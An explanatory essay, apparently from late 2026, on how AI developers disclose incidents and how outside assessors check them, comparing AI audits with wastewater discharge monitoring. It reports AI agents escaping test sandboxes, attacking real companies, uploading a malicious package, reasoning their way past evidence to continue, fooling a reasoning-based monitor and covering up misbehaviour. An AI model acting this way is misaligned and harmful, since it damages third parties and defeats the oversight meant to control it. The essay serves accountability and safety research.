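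In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When Anthropic published its report, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

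The search had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting files for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of model activity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

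On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

| Case | Who found it | Time from event to disclosure | Who judged the cause | What outsiders could check |
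|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 10 days | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood Research | METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published a report |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic | METR agreed terms for its own investigation, and Anthropic released one full record |
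| Anthropic's fourth case | Anthropic | More than seven months | Anthropic, in a preliminary assessment | METR's investigation includes it |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | UK AI Security Institute | Reported by the testers | Anthropic planned its own assessment | The testers ran the test themselves |

(OpenAI's 10 days run from July 11, when its agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.)

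Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking, and published the first three cases six days after finding them. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone had searched. The terms of METR's investigation are also fairly generous. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it.

In July, KQED warned that silence from Google, Meta and other developers didn't mean that nothing had happened to them. It was right about two of them. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Google made a similar disclosure in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

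OpenAI has disclosed other escapes. The day before it admitted its role at Hugging Face, it said that a different unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access.

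### How the explanation changed

A developer that reports an incident also gets to explain it first. In July, Anthropic described its three cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up, not the model. Claude had often written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what Claude believed.

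Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that account. It had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence the model saw. The model usually carried on even as the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

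The July report had also described the internal research model's behaviour as somewhat reassuring, because the model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. In most of the later reruns, the model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Both corrections made the incidents look worse, so anyone who read only the July report would have had too favourable a view of them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the corrections, and it says it made the original mistake because it wanted to disclose quickly. Still, a developer's first account of a cause is best treated as provisional.

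The same problem affects automatic monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

### What incident databases miss

Public databases would not have revealed most of these cases. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories and other published accounts, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news. Neither could have listed Anthropic's January break-in before September, because nobody had written about it.

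Incident databases built from news reports are better at recording harm that people can see, such as a fake video or a driverless car crash. They also cover companies that publish nothing about themselves. But their totals depend on what journalists find interesting, and the AI Incident Database's count of reports may include several articles about the same incident. The total could therefore rise because there was more harm, because more reporters were covering it, or because one case became famous.

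Reports to governments could fill some of these gaps, since a developer can report an event that nobody else saw, but the American definition leaves out most break-ins and near misses. Developers' own posts have included both, but only those the company noticed and chose to publish. Outside testers see only the models they test. Investigators can force a company to produce records, as California's subpoena did, but they usually start with a company that is already in the news.

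### More incidents or a better search

By September, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins, and many other developers had disclosed none. These counts are a poor basis for ranking developers, because they depend on how many incidents each developer finds as well as how many it has. English water companies' incident counts have the same weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer has 20 incidents a year and finds 75% of them, while another has 60 and finds 10%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 15 incidents and the second reports six.

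Comparing how much each developer searched is one way to tell the two apart. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If another developer reported no incidents, that would be evidence of safer models or better sandboxes if it had searched a similar number of similar runs, but would mean very little if it had published no search.

Developers could measure how many incidents a search misses by planting fake ones in their records and counting how many it finds. Anthropic's wider scan passed a small test of this kind when it found all four known cases again. However, a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The scan's first filter looked for signs of internet access, so it might miss an agent that broke into the company's internal systems without going online.

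A developer that usually finds incidents before its victims do is probably looking hard for them. Anthropic found its four incidents before the victims did, though only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to search. OpenAI was not the first to notice the incident at Hugging Face, and it had missed earlier warnings. It later admitted to more than 80 incidents, which may mean that it has since searched more thoroughly, that it has more incidents than other developers, or both.

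The mix of reported incidents can also indicate how well a developer searches for them. If a developer reports many trivial escapes and few serious ones, its search probably detects minor incidents well. A developer that reports only a disaster has probably missed the smaller incidents that came before it, as OpenAI's warning signs in May and June suggest. The most direct comparison would come from one outside team running the same search on several developers' records.

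### The argument over voluntary disclosure

Developers say that openness helps the whole industry. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, urged other companies to do similar reviews, and said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff look for ways to fix a failure instead of someone to punish. Anthropic's search began as a direct response to OpenAI's disclosure, which supports this argument.

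Arnold and Llerena also point out that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, it is unfair to companies that report incidents, because they attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent incidents, so that no company suffers for looking for problems. They also warn against tying the duty to report to a risk assessment without setting minimum standards for that assessment, because a company could then avoid reporting by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

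Critics reply that companies that disclose incidents voluntarily choose what to reveal. California's complaint calls OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face attack "self-serving" and accuses the company of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while it missed or ignored signs of escape. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data, but this did not cover Hugging Face, which found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

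Some people who want developers to get credit for voluntary disclosure also want stronger laws. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected or dangerous behaviour before anyone is harmed, including behaviour by unreleased models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI, which once opposed the state's AI legislation, has asked California to strengthen the law.

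The critics are more convincing about totals. An admitted break-in almost certainly happened, but a list of admissions doesn't show how many incidents the developer left out. The case for leniency is stronger on how developers will behave in future. OpenAI gave investigators the figure of more than 80 incidents, and the state then used it in the lawsuit. Other developers may decide it is safer not to count their incidents, unless the law requires them to look for incidents and penalises hiding one more heavily than having one.

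## Who checks AI developers' reports, and where the comparison with discharge data fails

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. An embedded assessor is an outsider with continuing access of this kind. How much a reader can learn from an assessor's report depends on who chose the assessor, who pays, what the assessor may see, and what the company can cut or delay.

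### METR at Anthropic

METR's team has "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, and they can use internal systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic itself chose METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

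METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies, including Anthropic, and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*. Developers give it free tokens, though, which are the units of model use that they normally sell. An auditor in Gujarat who offended a plant could lose income. If METR offended a developer, it could lose access to the developer's models, which would hurt its budget less but could leave it with little to report.

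Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR's November assessment, most of which took place before the new arrangement, suggests how broad those redactions can be. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It could also freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence.

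A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about those redactions on November 27. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply either the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Unlike an EPA inspector at a sewage works, the committee doesn't regulate the company it questioned. But its elected members still have to rely on METR's account of an alarming finding because they can't see the evidence behind it.

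Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to the company, has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

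The best reply to the concern about capture is that METR published a verdict that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was speeding up, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A captured auditor would have softened that verdict. But this doesn't answer the point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but an AI developer, unlike a bank, can end the arrangement.

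### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors: METR; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. The pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

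Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail and concedes that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also see some of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for problems such as deception. OpenAI pays for computing but pays Transluce nothing. It approves the people Transluce sends, decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides, and can request redactions. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

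The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, although internal models were the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The public will get a report on released models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so somebody with authority over the company will read them.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses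 to attest to it, Apollo can report the refusal.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that someone could exploit, but it could also hide bad news until after a release.

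Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but an assessor still has a conflict of interest if the company it assesses might buy it.

### Government testers

A government tester avoids some of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute is a public body, so developers neither employ nor pay its staff, and it reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during one of its own tests. But its work with Anthropic is cooperative (White calls it a partnership and a collaboration), whereas an EPA inspector can enter a plant without the manager's agreement.

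Governments also rely on the same small group of experts as the companies. The UK institute helps fund METR, which has a contract to advise the European AI Office. A government test and an independent one may therefore share some methods and mistakes.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by December 4, 2026, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A company couldn't choose these evaluators for their leniency or end their access after a bad report. It is less clear whether the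 public would learn more, because governments also withhold information, as California does with incident reports.

Illinois instead requires large developers, under SB 315, to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with the law. If "retain" means the developer chooses and pays the auditor, Illinois has adopted the arrangement that produced worthless audits in Gujarat.

### Proposals for stricter audits

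*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much an audit can rule out. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about one system. Level one is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all advanced AI. Level two requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company as a whole. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

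Auditors can rule out that the company is deceiving them about something important only at level four, and levels three and four aren't yet feasible. A favourable audit today is therefore good evidence against carelessness and overconfidence but weaker evidence against determined deception. Ofwat was in much the same position with Southern Water until it demanded internal documents.

The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from jobs at AI companies, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could benefit if developers had to accept more audits, but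 those organisations would also be subject to the new body's audits.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out terms for placing assessors inside a company. They pose seven questions: what assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what rules govern the work, what they publish and whom they tell about serious problems. At a minimum, they want assessors to check how well a developer monitors its own AI agents, whether those agents can evade their restrictions, and whether models behave as intended throughout training and use.

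The assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing further access. They would remain in place continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and would have to publish its response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, in some cases, to the government.

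Transluce's six weeks fall well short of this design, and so did the earlier pilots. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### What developers know and what outsiders find

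The best argument for relying on developers is that they know their systems best, as that investigation illustrates. Outsiders with six days can miss things that the system's engineers would notice at once. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to its own.

Brundage and colleagues reply that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", because the practice has a poor record in other industries. Two short exercises support this view. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with much the same result. Neither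 company had found these weaknesses itself, though both had good reason to look for them.

A sewage crew knows its plant better than any inspector does, just as a developer knows its model better than outsiders do. That is a reason to let the crew take the routine samples, but the crew still has a stake in the result. The same reasoning suggests that developers should run most of the tests and outsiders should decide which ones to repeat.

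### Checks on discharges and checks on AI

| Check | Discharge data | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers assigned Gujarat's auditors by lot | Developers choose their assessors |
| Central payment | A central fund paid a fixed fee | Donors fund METR, and Transluce takes no fee, but developers supply free computing |
| Backchecks | Engineers repeated a fifth of readings, unannounced | Outsiders repeat some tests, by arrangement |
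| Retained records | US plants keep monitoring records for at least three years, and inspectors can copy them | Developers hold very detailed logs, which outsiders see by agreement |
| Public data | EPA puts plants' figures on a public website | System cards and assessors' reports, in no common format and often with redactions |
| Penalties for concealment | Up to two years in prison for falsifying a monitoring method | Fines for some false statements, such as up to $1 million per violation in California |

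AI evaluation compares best with Gujarat's audits in how the evaluators are paid. Donations have given METR an income that doesn't depend on its findings, much as the central fund did for Gujarat's auditors. But this works only while donors keep giving, and it would be hard to extend to every developer.

Random assignment would be easy to introduce in principle. The lottery could be limited to groups with the right skills, provided each field had at least two or three of them. This would meet the usual objection that a lottery might send an expert on viruses to examine a system for monitoring agents. Backchecks would be harder to introduce, because the second assessor would need the same access as the first, and companies may hesitate to show their secrets to twice as many people.

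### Where AI is harder to check

Hampton's sewage works has a limit of 30 milligrams per litre and an approved way of measuring against it, but AI has few agreed limits or reference methods. Developers set their own danger thresholds, and two competent testers can get very different scores from the same model. Even so, it may be possible to check a developer's figure before everybody agrees on what counts as safe.

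But the five-day oxygen test is also a convention, since bacteria keep consuming oxygen after the fifth day. The test is useful because every plant runs it the same way, and AI evaluators could likewise agree on a method long before they agreed on a limit. The harder problem is that AI tests become less informative as models improve, so any reference method would need frequent replacement, and each replacement would make it harder to compare new results with old ones.

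There are also too few AI developers for most of the statistical methods that researchers have used on discharges. Gujarat's experiment had 473 plants. Suppose a regulator split twelve developers into two groups of six and checked one group more strictly. If four developers misreported, all four would fall in the same group by chance about 6% of the time, so finding all four in the group with weaker checks would not be conclusive evidence that stricter checks reduce misreporting.

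On the other hand, checking a small industry depends less on statistics. EPA can't station people at 60,000 plants, but a team of six at each of twelve developers would take only 72 people. Researchers could also compare a developer with itself, as Laplante and Rilstone did with Quebec's mills, by checking whether its results differ when outsiders are present.

Finding even 72 suitable people may be difficult. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that access matters, but so do assessors' expertise and repeatable tests.

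AI models change much faster than wastewater treatment plants. A discharge permit can last five years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that it expires automatically when a key assumption fails. They would check fast-changing features continuously and a company's safety culture and decision-making less often. This approach works well if an embedded assessor stays at the company, since one who leaves after six weeks can describe it only as it was then.

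A more basic difficulty is that testing can miss rare but severe harms. Frequent sampling soon catches a plant that often breaks its limit. But if a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without one. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it could cause up to 300 disasters daily.

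No realistic number of passed tests can prove that a catastrophe won't happen. Assessors can instead measure how well the safeguards work, for example by planting forbidden actions in an agent's activity to see whether the developer's monitor catches them. They can also study near misses, which are much more common than disasters. These methods can show that a developer is overconfident, but they can't give the probability of a catastrophe.

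The comparison is weakest where a model behaves differently when tested. Sampling wastewater doesn't change its chemistry, and if a manager cleans up only for visitors, an unannounced repeat check will usually reveal it. Such a check wouldn't reveal the same behaviour in a model that detects the test itself, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

The cars failed when tested on real roads, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to study models during ordinary work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' awareness of being tested as one reason why testing only the finished model isn't enough. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will look for attempts at subversion during the company's internal use of its models. It will also examine whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If not, even records of ordinary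 work could show fewer attempts than occurred.

### Where AI is easier to check

Environmental regulators can't retest a water sample, because testing uses it up. Even Gujarat's backchecks had to measure the discharge on a later day. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep a copy of a model's files and run it again from the same starting point. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and the reruns led it to withdraw its first explanation of the model's behaviour.

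Models' answers vary from run to run, so an exact retest must repeat the same conditions many times, and the wording may still differ. This is a minor problem. Access is a bigger one, because the developer decides who can run the copy of the tested model. An assessor also needs to know that the copy matches the model the developer tested. A developer could help by publishing a digital fingerprint of each model it tests, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files.

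AI developers can also log every action their agents take, whereas Hampton has no oxygen-demand figure for most days of the month. Developers can search these logs years later for a problem that nobody had thought of at the time. Full logs also make it much harder to choose a flattering moment to measure.

However, people can't read hundreds of millions of records, so they have to rely on other AI systems, which may miss things or share the weaknesses of the model under investigation. METR also warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any critical security system. A plant's bench sheets don't carry this particular risk, because the discharge they describe can't alter them. Logs are stronger evidence if the agents they describe can't alter them, for instance because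 a separate system stores each entry as soon as it arrives.

The last advantage is the staff, because experienced AI researchers can usually change employers more easily than sewage-plant operators can, and many speak in public. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the company's pilot unacceptable. A developer that wanted to hide a serious danger would have to keep many people quiet, including some who joined because they worried about such dangers.

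Employees are a weaker check on developers' reports than they may seem. They may hold shares that would lose value if they spoke out, and California's new whistleblower protection covers only some of them. Few people may know much about a secret project. Researchers can leave in protest, but the same mobility creates the social ties that Gyges warns about, because an assessor may have worked with the people being assessed or hope to work with them.

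Embedded assessors could make it easier for staff to speak up, because an employee can mention a worry over lunch without going to a newspaper. Apollo's terms limit this benefit by requiring OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before Apollo can publish what it heard. The rule is reasonable, since a casual remark may be wrong and employees might avoid assessors who could quote them. But assessors can still use a tip they can't publish. Just as the engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* told investigators about a hidden pipe, an employee could tell an Apollo researcher about a missing set of logs, and the researcher could ask to see them.
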